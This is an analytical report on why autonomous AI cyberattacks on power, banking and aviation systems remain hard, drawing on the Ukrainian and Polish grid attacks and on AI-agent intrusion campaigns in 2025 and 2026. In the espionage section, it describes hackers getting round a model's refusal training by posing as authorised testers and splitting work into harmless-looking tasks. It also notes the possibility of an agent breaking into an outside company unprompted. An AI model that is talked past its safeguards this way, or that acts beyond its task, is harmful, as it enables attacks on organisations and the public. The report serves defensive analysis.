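# Barriers to autonomous AI cyberattacks on power, banking and aviation systems

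## Background: infrastructure systems, AI agents and five kinds of barrier

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would quickly harm a whole society. Electric power, banking and aviation are among the clearest examples, and water utilities belong with power companies because they use similar control equipment. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it carry out a series of actions towards a goal. An attack is autonomous when an agent chooses and carries out the steps of the intrusion and a person at most sets the goal.

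By the end of 2026, AI agents could break into many ordinary organisations with little human direction, but no publicly known autonomous attack had caused a large blackout, stopped a national payment system or grounded air traffic. Much of the reason is how infrastructure companies arrange their computers.

### Office computers and the systems behind them

A power company has the same kinds of information technology (IT) as any other large firm, including email, billing databases, a website and staff accounts. It also has operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and turbines. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual layout for a grid. A control centre holds a server, the operators' screens and the engineers' workstations.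 At substations and other field sites, often far away, small industrial computers read the sensors and operate the breakers. Some of them are programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which run a machine or process directly. The control centre collects readings from each site every few seconds or every minute, and operators send new settings when they need to. Between these exchanges, the field devices keep running their own programs.

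An intruder with access to an operator's screen can in principle do whatever the operator can do, across a whole region, while one who has taken over a single PLC controls only what that device controls, perhaps one pump.

Office machines last three to five years, and staff can reboot them when they like. OT often stays in service for 10 to 15 years or longer, and engineers have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. Older devices may lack encryption, error logs or even passwords. This mattered less when OT was kept separate. Companies have since connected it to office networks so managers can see production figures and engineers can make repairs remotely, and NIST warns that it is now far less isolated.

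The main remedy is segmentation, which means dividing a network so that control of one part does not give control of another. NIST recommends a buffer network between the office and control sides, firewalls that block direct traffic between them, and separate accounts for each side. Some owners do none of this and leave a device internet-exposed, meaning directly reachable from the public internet, so an attacker has no boundary to cross.

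A bank's most important systems are software: the ledger of customers' balances, the systems that exchange payment orders with other banks, and the link to the central bank, where banks settle what they owe one another. These run on computers much like those in the bank's offices, so protection comes largely from access rights, rules that require a second person to approve large payments, and staff who reconcile the accounts afterwards. A thief needs only one false payment to get through, but an attacker who wants to stop payments across a country has to reach a system that many banks share, and breaking into a single bank does not provide that access.

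In aviation, different organisations run the business IT and the operational systems. Airlines and airports depend on business IT for booking, check-in and baggage. An air traffic service has radar and other surveillance, flight-plan data, radio, and controllers who use them to keep aircraft apart. NIST cites air traffic control as a case too complex for preset programs alone, where human operators must make sure that each control action is appropriate. When a check-in system fails, passengers queue at the terminal. When controllers lose some of their equipment, they reduce traffic, if necessary with a ground stop, which is an order that holds departures on the ground. This happened in the United States in November 2026.

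### From entry to effect

An attack on infrastructure has six stages. The attacker first enters the organisation, often through a stolen password, a deceptive email or an unpatched server, and then spreads from the first machine to others and to accounts with more rights. The attacker then has to find the system that matters, understand how it works at that site, cause an effect, and sustain the effect while the owner tries to recover.

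Assante and Lee (2015), in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, divide such a sequence into two stages. They write that the first, up to the breach of the control system, resembles ordinary espionage. In the second, the attacker has to develop a capability tailored to one installation, usually from stolen documents, and then test it on similar or identical equipment. For a serious effect, the attacker may have to buy that equipment, and the work may leave a long gap between the break-in and the attack.

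This is why stealing data is much easier than causing a chosen effect. Many databases are worth stealing, and a data thief can stop after finding one. A failed attempt has few consequences, and the thief can sell the copy without understanding the business it came from. An attacker who wants to black out a particular town at a particular hour has to know which breakers feed it, how the protective equipment will react and what the operators will do next. Mistakes also do more damage on a control network. Assante and Lee warn that merely searching one for devices can interrupt communications or make a component fail. An intruder may therefore cause an outage by accident long before the plan is ready.

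Some effects are also harder to achieve than others. Blocking a control system is, in their account, significantly easier than manipulating the process in a planned way or attacking in a way that leaves the attacker able to attack again. Cutting off the operators' view of the process is simpler than feeding them false readings that look normal. Stealing money is probably between data theft and sabotage in difficulty. The thief has to get a payment order through the bank's approvals and move the money before anyone recalls it, which requires some knowledge of procedure but no physics.

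Two things weaken this picture. An attacker can skip the first stages if a device is exposed to the internet, but may then have little idea what the device does. A large effect also does not always need a precise cause. In an example from NIST, a fault in the microwave links used to monitor a transmission grid leaves operators unable to see the grid's state. A large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance cascades into a wide blackout. But grid operators plan for the loss of any single large component, so an imprecise attack would also need favorable conditions, such as a grid already under strain.

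### The five barriers

Five kinds of barrier make it hard for an attacker to cause a large effect. In the table, technical barriers come from networks and software, operational barriers from how people run a site day to day, and organisational barriers from limits on what a group can staff, pay for and coordinate.

| Barrier | The difficulty | Where it bites | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Reaching the system that matters, as opposed to some system of the same organisation | Entry, spread, finding the system | Technical |
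| Reliability | Completing many dependent steps without a fatal mistake | Every stage, and more as the steps add up | Technical |
| Detection | Defenders may notice and stop the attack before it has its effect | Entry, spread, finding the system, preparing the effect | Operational |
| Context knowledge | Understanding a particular site, its process and its procedures well enough to cause a chosen effect | Understanding, effect | Operational |
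| Operational capacity | Preparing, coordinating and sustaining action against many targets with many different skills | Effect, sustaining it | Organisational |

A single weak connection, such as a supplier's remote maintenance link, can defeat the access barrier despite careful segmentation. Assante and Lee note that attackers may break into a supplier first for this reason.

The reliability barrier arises because the chance of a fatal mistake grows with the number of steps. If an agent gets through each step without a fatal mistake with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets through *n* of them with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% a step, a 20-step intrusion succeeds about 36% of the time; at 99% it succeeds about 82% of the time. Real steps are not independent, and an agent that can notice an error and try again does much better than the formula implies. Agents used to be bad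 at this. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that they typically failed by running irrelevant commands, losing track of the state of the operation, and being unable to recover from simple errors without human help. Its evidence predates the summer of 2026, and agents have improved since.

Detection is harder to measure, and most published tests of AI agents include no defender. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) point out that tests against active defenders are much more complex and expensive to build, and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. They still want such tests because agents have become too capable for the simpler ones. Evidence from real networks is mixed. Assante and Lee consider a well-designed control network easier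 to defend than an office network because an intruder must pass many layers of systems and sensors, but they concede that the industry has poor visibility into its own networks. Defenders also cannot observe an attacker who is studying stolen drawings or testing an attack on a bench elsewhere.

Opinion differs most on the context-knowledge barrier. According to *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026), AI creates no new category of attack on OT, but a model can combine vendor manuals, job adverts, procurement notices and forum posts into a profile of a plant before any intrusion starts, and the attacker may begin with a better picture of the plant than the defender has. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *SoK*, a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO. They find that IT techniques may carry over to industrial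 equipment and that AI reduces the effort, but that an effective attack still depends on knowledge of the protocols, the process, the safety constraints and the engineering of the particular site. The difficulty depends largely on how much of that knowledge is written down. A model can quickly gather manuals and diagrams, but it cannot as easily learn that a valve is stuck or that the night shift ignores a certain alarm.

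Operational capacity matters most when an attacker must hit several sites. Ten substations may use equipment from several makers, each requiring separate preparation, and crews will be repairing the first substation while the attacker is still working on the last. The chance of discovery also grows with the number of sites. If each of 30 sites independently has a 5% chance of detecting the attack before the planned time, the chance that none does is about 21%. AI could lower this barrier more than the others, because copies of an agent cost far less than trained people. The copies would still need computers, money, hidden communication channels and a way to coordinate.

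### How much of the work the AI does

The term "AI-powered attack" covers a wide range of cases, including phishing emails written with AI's help. This report sorts them into four levels. At the first level, AI gives advice or writes code, and a person does the rest. At the second, AI carries out tasks, and a person decides what comes next. At the third, a person sets the goal and AI runs the intrusion. At the fourth, AI acts without a person setting the goal. Only the third and fourth levels count as autonomous attacks.

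*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) offers a finer scale for security tools, with six levels modelled on those for self-driving cars. The scale runs from no tools to full autonomy, and no tool had reached the highest level when the paper was published. It measures how much a tool can do alone, including repairs, regardless of who chose the target. Mayoral-Vilches mainly criticizes how such tools are marketed. The company XBOW advertised a "fully autonomous" tester that topped a public ranking of bug hunters, but its own security staff reviewed each finding before submission. By his standard, a system is not fully autonomous if a person can veto it at any point.

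Most known misuse is low on the four-level scale. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% used Anthropic's models to develop capabilities, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used them to move through a victim's network, although 80% were working with Claude Code, a tool that can act by itself. The main exception was an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, which reached the upper end of the second level. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in only at critical decisions.

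Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from beginning to end. They attributed this to the length of such attacks, which agents could not yet complete reliably. The fourth level does not require a malicious user. For example, an agent working on a tester's exercise could break into an outside company without anyone having asked it to.

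### What limits the damage afterwards

An intruder who gets past all five barriers still faces the fallback arrangements that operators keep for any kind of failure. NIST advises owners to design systems that step down gradually from normal automatic operation to emergency operation with more human involvement, and then to manual operation with no automation. On a grid, manual operation means that crews drive to substations and close breakers by hand, as Ukrainian utilities did after the 2015 blackout. Air traffic controllers without radar can keep aircraft apart using timing and position reports, but they can handle far fewer flights. Banks can delay payments, switch to a backup site and correct the books later. They can often cancel a false entry, whereas a grid operator cannot undo the damage to a burnt-out transformer.

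Dangerous processes, such as those in refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants, typically also have safety systems. These use their own sensors, logic and valves to bring a plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a set limit. Engineers traditionally kept them completely separate from the ordinary controls so that a failure in one could not disable the other. Some newer designs combine the two, and Assante and Lee warn that putting both on one network greatly reduces the attacker's work.

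These protections have limits. The safe state is often a shutdown, which protects workers but may cause the outage the attacker wanted. Backup equipment helps against breakdowns, but NIST cautions that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack, since an intruder can attack the backup in the same way. Manual operation requires staff who still know how to do it, and enough of them to run every site at once.

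### Why the evidence is partial

Companies seldom publish the details of a break-in, and OT systems may have recorded few of them. Those who do publish often have something to sell. Mayoral-Vilches, who criticises the marketing of others, works for a firm that develops a rival tool. Anthropic can see only its own users, and Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts because they had enough detail to classify. Such figures leave out attackers who run open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and use without the developer's supervision.

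Even with good records, investigators often have to infer the AI's share of the work from an attack's speed, style or number of targets. Bengio and colleagues caution that a rise in attacks may reflect AI assistance or just better detection. Of the sources that Thapa and colleagues coded, 157 dealt with new capabilities for attack and defence and only 23 with how failures spread from one system to another. They judge the evidence to be uneven across sectors and strongest for assisted or semi-autonomous attacks. None of these counts would include an intruder who has entered a utility and is waiting to act.

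## Human-run attacks on the Ukrainian and Polish power grids, 2015 to 2025

Russian state hackers attacked power companies in Ukraine in 2015, 2016 and 2022, and energy sites in Poland in December 2025. People planned and ran all of these attacks, so they show what a grid attack required of a skilled team before AI agents could do much of the work.

### Ukraine, December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers struck three regional distribution companies in Ukraine within half an hour of one another, and about 225,000 customers lost power. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that several people outside the companies logged in with genuine credentials, probably stolen earlier, and opened the breakers remotely. A US government team based this account on documents and on interviews in Ukraine with staff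 at six organisations, and could not examine the technical evidence itself.

The preparation is clearer in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), which Assante, Lee and a colleague at the SANS training institute wrote with E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. The attackers appear to have got in more than six months before the outage. They emailed Office documents to staff on the companies' office networks. The documents prompted readers to switch on macros, small programs embedded in a file, so the attackers needed no software flaw. They then collected passwords, moved through the office network and found the remote connection to the control network, which apparently required no second proof of identity.

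Attacking the control systems took more work. Each company ran a different one, and the attackers had to learn all three. They also wrote destructive firmware (the software built into a device) for the converters that carry commands from the control centre to the substations. E-ISAC and SANS have high confidence that the attackers tested their tools beforehand, probably on similar equipment of their own. Some useful information was public, because suppliers had posted lists of the substation equipment online.

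On the day of the attack, the attackers locked operators out of their workstations and opened the breakers. They loaded the malicious firmware so that operators could not reclose the breakers from the control centre, and they wiped computers. At one or more of the companies, they also scheduled the backup power supply to cut out and flooded the call centre with thousands of calls.

The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within hours. Kyivoblenergo, which serves the Kyiv region, lost 30 substations for three hours, and SecurityWeek reports that the longest outages lasted up to six hours. Two months later, all three companies were still operating under constraints.

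The attackers needed most of a year to get past the access and context-knowledge barriers. There was almost no detection barrier, since the companies seem not to have continuously monitored their control networks. Operational capacity limited the attack, because the attackers could open breakers remotely but could not stop crews from driving out to close them, and they had prepared for only three companies. E-ISAC and SANS rated the impact on the national power system as low, and it was tiny compared with the $100 billion blackout considered in one detailed risk model.

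### Ukraine, 2016 and 2022

The next attack hit a transmission substation near Kyiv on 17 December 2016. It cut about 200 megawatts, roughly a fifth of the city's consumption, for an hour, according to OT Security Notes (2026). In 2015 people had opened the breakers themselves, but this time malware known as Industroyer or Crashoverride did it. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) identifies it as the first malware to disrupt a grid semi-autonomously. It was an ordinary program without any AI, and its developers had decided beforehand what it would do.

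The malware also contained a tool for disabling protective relays, the devices that disconnect a line when they detect a dangerous current. If the relays had been disabled while operators hurried to reconnect the substation, a fault could have destroyed equipment. The industrial security company Dragos regards the outage as only the first step towards such an attack. The main barrier in this case was reliability. The attack worked up to the opening of the breakers, but the later step against the relays failed, so a plan that may have aimed at physical damage caused an hour without power.

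In April 2022, weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, Sandworm, the Russian military intelligence group behind the 2016 attack, prepared a new version of its malware for high-voltage substations. The group had been inside a Ukrainian power company's network since February at the latest and had timed the malware to run on the evening of 8 April. Ukraine's computer emergency team, working with the security company ESET, detected the attack very late but stopped it. Officials reported no blackout and said that about two million people could have lost power.

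Sandworm tried again that October with much less preparation, as little as two months according to Mandiant, the security firm that investigated. Instead of special malware, the attackers used functions already in the victim's control software to send commands to the breakers, while Russian missiles were striking the grid. Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026), like other later retellings, describes the intrusion as simply cutting the power.

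The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer (2024), in *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War*, is much more doubtful. Mandiant reported an unscheduled outage, but Victor Zhora, then head of the Ukrainian agency responsible for cybersecurity, told Maschmeyer that it was unclear whether the intrusion or the missiles had caused it. Nobody has published how many customers were affected or how long the outage lasted. Maschmeyer also disputes the two-month figure. The 2016 malware had carried commands for control software from the same product line, and he thinks success in 2022 would have been extremely unlikely without the knowledge Sandworm gained in 2015 and 2016.

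### Poland, December 2025

The attacks in Poland on 29 December 2025 covered far more sites. In snowy, very cold weather, the attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a large combined heat and power plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes most of the attacks.

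At each farm, the attackers targeted the usually unstaffed substation that connects it to the grid. The substation's firewall was reachable from the internet and required only a password. CERT Polska could not recover complete logs, but it notes that the industry often reuses passwords across many facilities, so one stolen login may have given access to several. Many devices in the substations still had their factory passwords. The attackers loaded corrupted firmware onto the controllers that link the substation to the grid operator, deleted files from other controllers, and reset the communication equipment so that nobody could reach it.

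The operators could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating power. A CISA alert, reprinted in the trade magazine Manufacturing Business Technology, describes the same outcome. Three things limited the damage. Grid companies in Poland typically require a substation to communicate with them over a simple serial link, which makes it harder to get from a farm into the grid company's network. Some operator screens survived because someone had changed the default password. The destruction was also at least partly automated in a crude way. It went through the devices in numerical order, and when it failed on one, it stopped in that part of the network.

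CERT Polska judged that the attackers' level of access also put generation at risk, but analyses showed that losing all 30 sites together would not have destabilised the Polish grid. Thirty small sites were too few to do that, so the attackers' operational capacity again limited the attack, although this time they had found a way to add targets with little extra effort.

An intruder was in the large heat plant's network between March and July 2025, focused on machines with "scada" in their names (the usual term for a control centre's supervisory system), and copied the database of staff credentials. CERT Polska could not confirm that this was the group behind the December attack. On 29 December the attackers used administrator rights to send a wiper, a program that destroys data, to computers across the company. The antivirus software did not recognise it, but a second security product, which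 had planted decoy files that raise an alarm when altered, stopped it on more than 100 machines where it was already running. The attackers tried a modified version the same day, which also failed.

This is the clearest case of the detection barrier working, but it nearly failed. The same kind of software had flagged an attempt to steal credentials months earlier, and the intruders were still able to return.

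A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, did suffer a physical effect. Because maintenance was under way, its staff blamed a contractor and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska, which knew about the other attacks, investigated further and took more than three months to reconstruct the attackers' route. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, describes how they went from a wind farm to a cellular router, and through it to a private mobile network that a grid company used to communicate with its remote sites. Any device on that network could contact any other, including a PLC at the heat plant that still had its factory password and was connected to the plant's control network.

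The attackers tried twice to log in to the plant's own firewall and failed, but they got into the network anyway. They studied it from 18 to 25 December. On the 29th they stopped the controllers for the steam turbine and the water treatment system and locked them with new passwords. They also tried to reach some motor drives but failed because they were connecting to the wrong port. Staff began recovery at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still inside the network. They reset the controllers and reloaded the programs from backup, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

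Accounts of how close Poland came to disaster differ. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* says 500,000 people could have lost electricity. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that a senior Polish minister spoke of coming "very close" to a blackout on that scale. CERT Polska also gives a figure of half a million, but for heat customers. At the large plant, it describes an attempt to destroy data but no attack on the boilers or turbines. Losing its computers might have forced the plant to stop in bitter weather, which would have been serious but different from a blackout.

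Who carried out the attack also matters for the baseline. CERT Polska matched the attackers' servers and routers to a group associated with Russia's security service, the FSB, and the UK and the EU blamed the FSB's Centre 16 in July 2026. The Hacker News reported that ESET and Dragos had named a different group with moderate confidence. CERT Polska found some resemblance to Sandworm's tools, but it was too weak to settle who was responsible. If the FSB group acted alone, the attack was its first publicly described destructive one, and the group did not have Sandworm's ten years of practice attacking grids.

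At the manufacturer, the attackers used a different wiper, a script. CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written one of its functions, because the style differed from the rest and the comments included nonsense that a human programmer was unlikely to have written. The function overwrote only about two-thirds of each file, apparently to save time, but in practice it was slower than overwriting the whole file. This use of AI falls at the lowest of the four levels.

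| Attack | Known preparation | Effect | Duration | What mainly limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | More than six months | About 225,000 customers without power | Three to six hours | Operational capacity: crews closed the breakers by hand |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Estimates differ | About a fifth of Kyiv's consumption cut | One hour | Reliability: the step against the relays failed |
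| Ukraine, April 2022 | About two months | No reported outage | None | Detection |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | About two months, plus earlier experience | Cannot be separated from missile damage | Unpublished | Unclear |
| Poland, wind and solar farms, December 2025 | Weeks at least | Remote control lost, generation unaffected | No outage | Operational capacity: too little generation to matter |
| Poland, large heat plant | Possibly nine months | Data on some machines destroyed | No outage | Detection |
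| Poland, smaller heat plant | 11 days in the plant's network | Turbine and water treatment stopped | Short | Operational capacity: staff restored controllers from backup |

### Why the effects were short and hard to repeat

Opening a circuit breaker does not damage it. In each attack that shut something down, the owners could return the equipment to its earlier state, and people on site could do this without the computers that the attackers had taken over. The attackers understood this, and in 2015 and in Poland they put most of their extra effort into wiping computers, ruining communication devices and changing passwords, which delayed the repair by hours. An outage of weeks would require damage to equipment that is slow to replace, and the one apparent attempt at that, in 2016, failed.

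Manual switching worked in 2015 partly because Ukrainian utilities still had the crews for it. E-ISAC and SANS caution that a similar attack might have a different impact in another country.

Site-specific engineering made the attacks hard to repeat. The three control systems of 2015 each needed separate study, and the attackers could not have reused all of that work against a fourth company. In Poland, the attackers damaged equipment at 30 farms in a single day by exploiting what the sites had in common, such as exposed firewalls, similar devices and factory passwords, but this was enough only to break the communications. At the smaller heat plant, where they did stop a process, they first spent a week finding out what was on the network. No known operation has yet combined detailed work on individual sites with an attack on many sites at once.

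An attack that causes a blackout also draws investigators, who publish its methods. ESET and Dragos published analyses of the 2016 malware within six months, and ESET helped respond when its successor appeared in 2022. CERT Polska released its malware samples with rules for detecting them, and advised energy companies to treat private mobile networks as no safer than the internet. Such advice reaches other companies slowly, and the weaknesses that let attackers into Ukrainian companies in 2015, including remote access protected only by a password, were still present in Poland ten years later. Attackers can therefore expect to find another way in somewhere, though probably not the same way into the same company.

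### Access held in reserve

Some attackers never cause a disruption, though not necessarily because anything stopped them. In 2023 Microsoft gave the name Volt Typhoon to a Chinese state group inside US infrastructure. In February 2024 US agencies reported that the group had kept its access to some victims' IT networks for at least five years. The victims included energy, water, transport and communications organisations. The agencies saw little sign of ordinary espionage and judged that the group was positioning itself to cross into OT and disrupt services in a major crisis or a conflict with the United States. No publicly known outage has followed.

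Motive is the most likely explanation. Blacking out an American city in peacetime would gain China little, would reveal its access, and could bring retaliation that went well beyond cyberattacks. Russia faced a weaker deterrent in Ukraine, where it was already fighting. The UK and the EU responded to the Polish attack with a public accusation and sanctions that also covered other Russian activity. The barriers may also have played a part. Five years in an office network do not prove that the group could have stopped a turbine, and nobody outside the group knows how much of the second stage it had prepared.

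Intruders who wait also risk losing their access. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a study of cyber operations as strategic weapons, points out that a small change to a target's software or settings can cut off an intruder who has spent years getting in. Once defenders find the access, as they did with Volt Typhoon, they can begin to remove it.

Past attacks are an uncertain guide to future ones. The teams that could attack a large grid mostly worked for governments that risked retaliation, and groups with less to fear from retaliation mostly lacked the skill. A tool that supplied the skill would also weaken deterrence, because some of its users would have no country to retaliate against.

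### Speed, intensity and control

In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer offers a general explanation for these modest results. He sees a cyber operation as closer to the work of a spy or saboteur than to a bombing raid, because it turns an opponent's own systems against their owner and has to stay secret until it does. This limits the operation's speed (how soon it takes effect after it starts), its intensity (how badly each target suffers and how many targets there are), and the attacker's control over the system and what happens through it. Improving any one of these, he argues, tends to weaken the other two.

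It takes time to find weaknesses that the designers missed and to learn how a system will react. An attacker in a hurry knows the system less well, so the effect will probably be weaker or hit something unintended. Large effects increase the risk of discovery beforehand and of collateral damage afterwards. His main test is the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, because these limits should matter least when a strong cyber power has years to act against a weaker neighbour.

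The wartime record mostly fits this pattern. From 2022, Russian groups used more than 20 different wipers against Ukraine. These were built quickly and had limited effects, and none spread out of control as the NotPetya malware had in 2017. The malware that disabled satellite modems on the day of the invasion was far more damaging, but it probably took over a year to prepare and also cut off thousands of customers elsewhere in Europe. The March 2022 attack on the internet provider Ukrtelecom fits less well. It took a month to prepare, cut off more than 80% of the company's customers for nearly a day, and did no damage elsewhere. Maschmeyer attributes this to the attackers' use of a login belonging to an employee in occupied territory, which hackers working from a distance would not have had.

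He treats the October 2022 grid attack in a similar way. He concedes that the shorter preparation was a real improvement, but he attributes it to learning and says the trade-off holds only for a given set of circumstances, which includes the attackers' level of skill. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any operation that does better on all three counts can be explained as a change in circumstances. AI might be such a change. A reviewer in Lawfare found his case against the hype about cyber power more convincing than the general theory built on it.

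Bahrami and colleagues accept that cyber operations have disappointed, but they attribute this to human limits on how fast analysts can study targets, how many exploits a team can write, and how many campaigns it can run at once. An AI system could in principle watch a target continuously, notice when a password or a setting changes, keep several ways in, and replace a tool as soon as defenders expose it. The attacker would give up less control in exchange for speed. They also suggest comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If an attacker can disable systems faster than the owner can restore them, reversible damage becomes lasting in practice.

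Their evidence does not fully support their argument. Much of it concerns finding software flaws and writing malware, where AI has plainly improved, and they acknowledge that the open literature contains no complete example of an AI-enabled strategic campaign. Their best evidence that an attack can be repeated comes from Iran, where an operation they attribute to Israel disabled about 80% of petrol stations in 2021 and another disabled about 70% in 2023. That counts against the idea that a country improves its defences after a first attack. But the 2021 attack came before capable language models were widely available, and AI's role in the 2023 attack is an inference. They grant that AI also speeds up patching and detection, though they expect attackers to benefit more for now because an attacker needs only one way in and has no compliance rules to follow. Two of them, including one of the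 two lead authors, work for Dreadnode, a company that builds AI agents for offensive security.

The disagreement is mainly about how much of the delay in these attacks was due to labour, and a good deal of it was. In 2015 the attackers had to learn three control systems. In Poland a program stopped at the first device that did not respond as expected, where an agent able to diagnose the error might have continued. An agent that had checked its own survey of the heat plant would probably have found the right port for the motor drives. In such cases AI could speed up an attack without much loss of control.

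Other delays had nothing to do with labour. More labour would not have recovered a properly changed password, or shown how a particular relay would behave if the attackers had no similar equipment to test on. It would also have done little against the Ukrainian crews in 2015, because once they had taken a substation off remote control, the attackers had no connection through which to reopen its breakers.

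## AI agents against ordinary companies and agencies, 2025 and 2026

During 2025 and 2026, AI agents took over much of the work in the early stages of an intrusion, from finding a way in to collecting passwords and copying data. Their targets were mostly websites, cloud accounts and business software that anyone can reach over the internet. Few had the kind of control network that took the attackers in Ukraine months to reach and learn, so the results show what agents can do where most of the barriers are low.

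### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by users of its models. Hackers whom the company linked to the Chinese state had directed Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They broke into a few and stole sensitive information. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that the hackers launched the attacks more or less at the press of a button, according to Realtid's *"Ett knapptryck"*, a Swedish report on the interview.

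Claude's developers train it to refuse such work. Another Swedish report, Dagens PS's *Cyberattacker ökar kraftigt när hackare tar hjälp av AI*, describes how the hackers got round this by posing as security consultants on an authorised test and splitting the job into small tasks that each looked harmless.

Anthropic's estimate that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work measures effort rather than difficulty, and success may have depended on the few decisions that people still made. In a later analysis, Anthropic gave the campaign its highest risk score, although the hackers used about as many techniques as groups it rates as a medium risk. It attributes the danger to how the agent chained the stages together. This lowered the operational-capacity barrier, since a small team could work on 30 organisations at once. The access barrier fell less, because most of the 30 kept the hackers out.

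### A hundred break-ins for about $5,000

Attackers with much less skill were soon doing similar things. Researchers at OALABS recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server where one attacker had run Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that he often typed only vague instructions and left Claude to research the target, look for weaknesses and write the attack code.

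The hacker behind a larger campaign that autumn barely supervised the AI agents, which ran on Cairn, an open-source platform that sets several agents to work on a problem. Cairn's author says it was never meant for hacking. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, searched the internet for copies of Cairn that users had accidentally left publicly visible. From about 2 October 2026 he found around two dozen in malicious use and could watch the agents at work. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* describes the most prolific of these users, a Chinese speaker who began attacking online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan on 25 September.

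The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. By mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at more than 100, typically after about 23 hours of probing. At one big company they found no weakness in the main public application, so they searched for related systems, found a control panel, and after hours of trial and error reported that they could run commands on its server. Fagerland estimated that the whole campaign cost roughly $5,000. According to TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents*, the hacker seems to have wanted lasting access to shops' payment systems.

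The appliance maker SharkNinja told Reuters that the agents had reached a standalone site holding only product support information. The engine maker Cummins said it was investigating a site that a supplier ran for it, and the tractor maker Deere said it had found no sign that anyone had seen sensitive information. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. The count of breaches comes from the agents' own records, which may overstate their success, although Reuters identified the victims independently and two smaller businesses acknowledged break-ins.

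Fagerland considers the Cairn intrusions to be attacks that AI carried out from beginning to end. Nobody had yet reported an attack of that kind when Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026. The Cairn intrusions belong at the third of the four levels of AI involvement.

### ARTEX and the FBI alert

ARTEX is a tool for breaking into networks. A developer known as Autumn-27 released it in July 2026, saying it was for authorised security tests. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and a planning agent divides the work among other agents. ARTEX has no AI model of its own and connects to whichever one the user chooses.

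Criminals and state hackers adopted ARTEX within weeks. The FBI alert *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) reports attacks since at least August on organisations in finance, energy, government, defence, healthcare and other sectors, including South Korean lenders. Some intruders gained privileged access, roughly the powers of an administrator, less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. That time is not comparable to the months of preparation for the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, because administrator rights on the office network were only an early stage of that attack.

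The FBI found that ARTEX is particularly good at exploiting supplier portals, staff apps, old services and other systems that get less attention than a company's main applications. A power company has many such systems. Most control no equipment, but a supplier portal may lead an attacker to someone with a connection to the plant.

ARTEX also sends bursts of traffic that should set off alarms, and in one set of attempts the FBI lists, security software stopped the agents from moving to the servers that manage a network's accounts. But Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) quotes Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, who points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. That decision is harder at a power company, because an outage there needs planning. However, an intruder who has to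 cross from the office side to the control side will usually need more than three hours, which gives a slow defender another chance to stop the attack. Future attacks may also be harder to detect, because the agents already list computers that lack the victim's security software, which is what a stealthier attacker would do first.

The developer withdrew ARTEX from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but copies and a paid version kept circulating. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 appeared after the withdrawal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

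Later warnings were broader. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports many incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. It says agentic tools use the same techniques and exploit the same weaknesses as before, but faster and against more organisations. On 5 December the FBI described ARTEX as one example of a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*).

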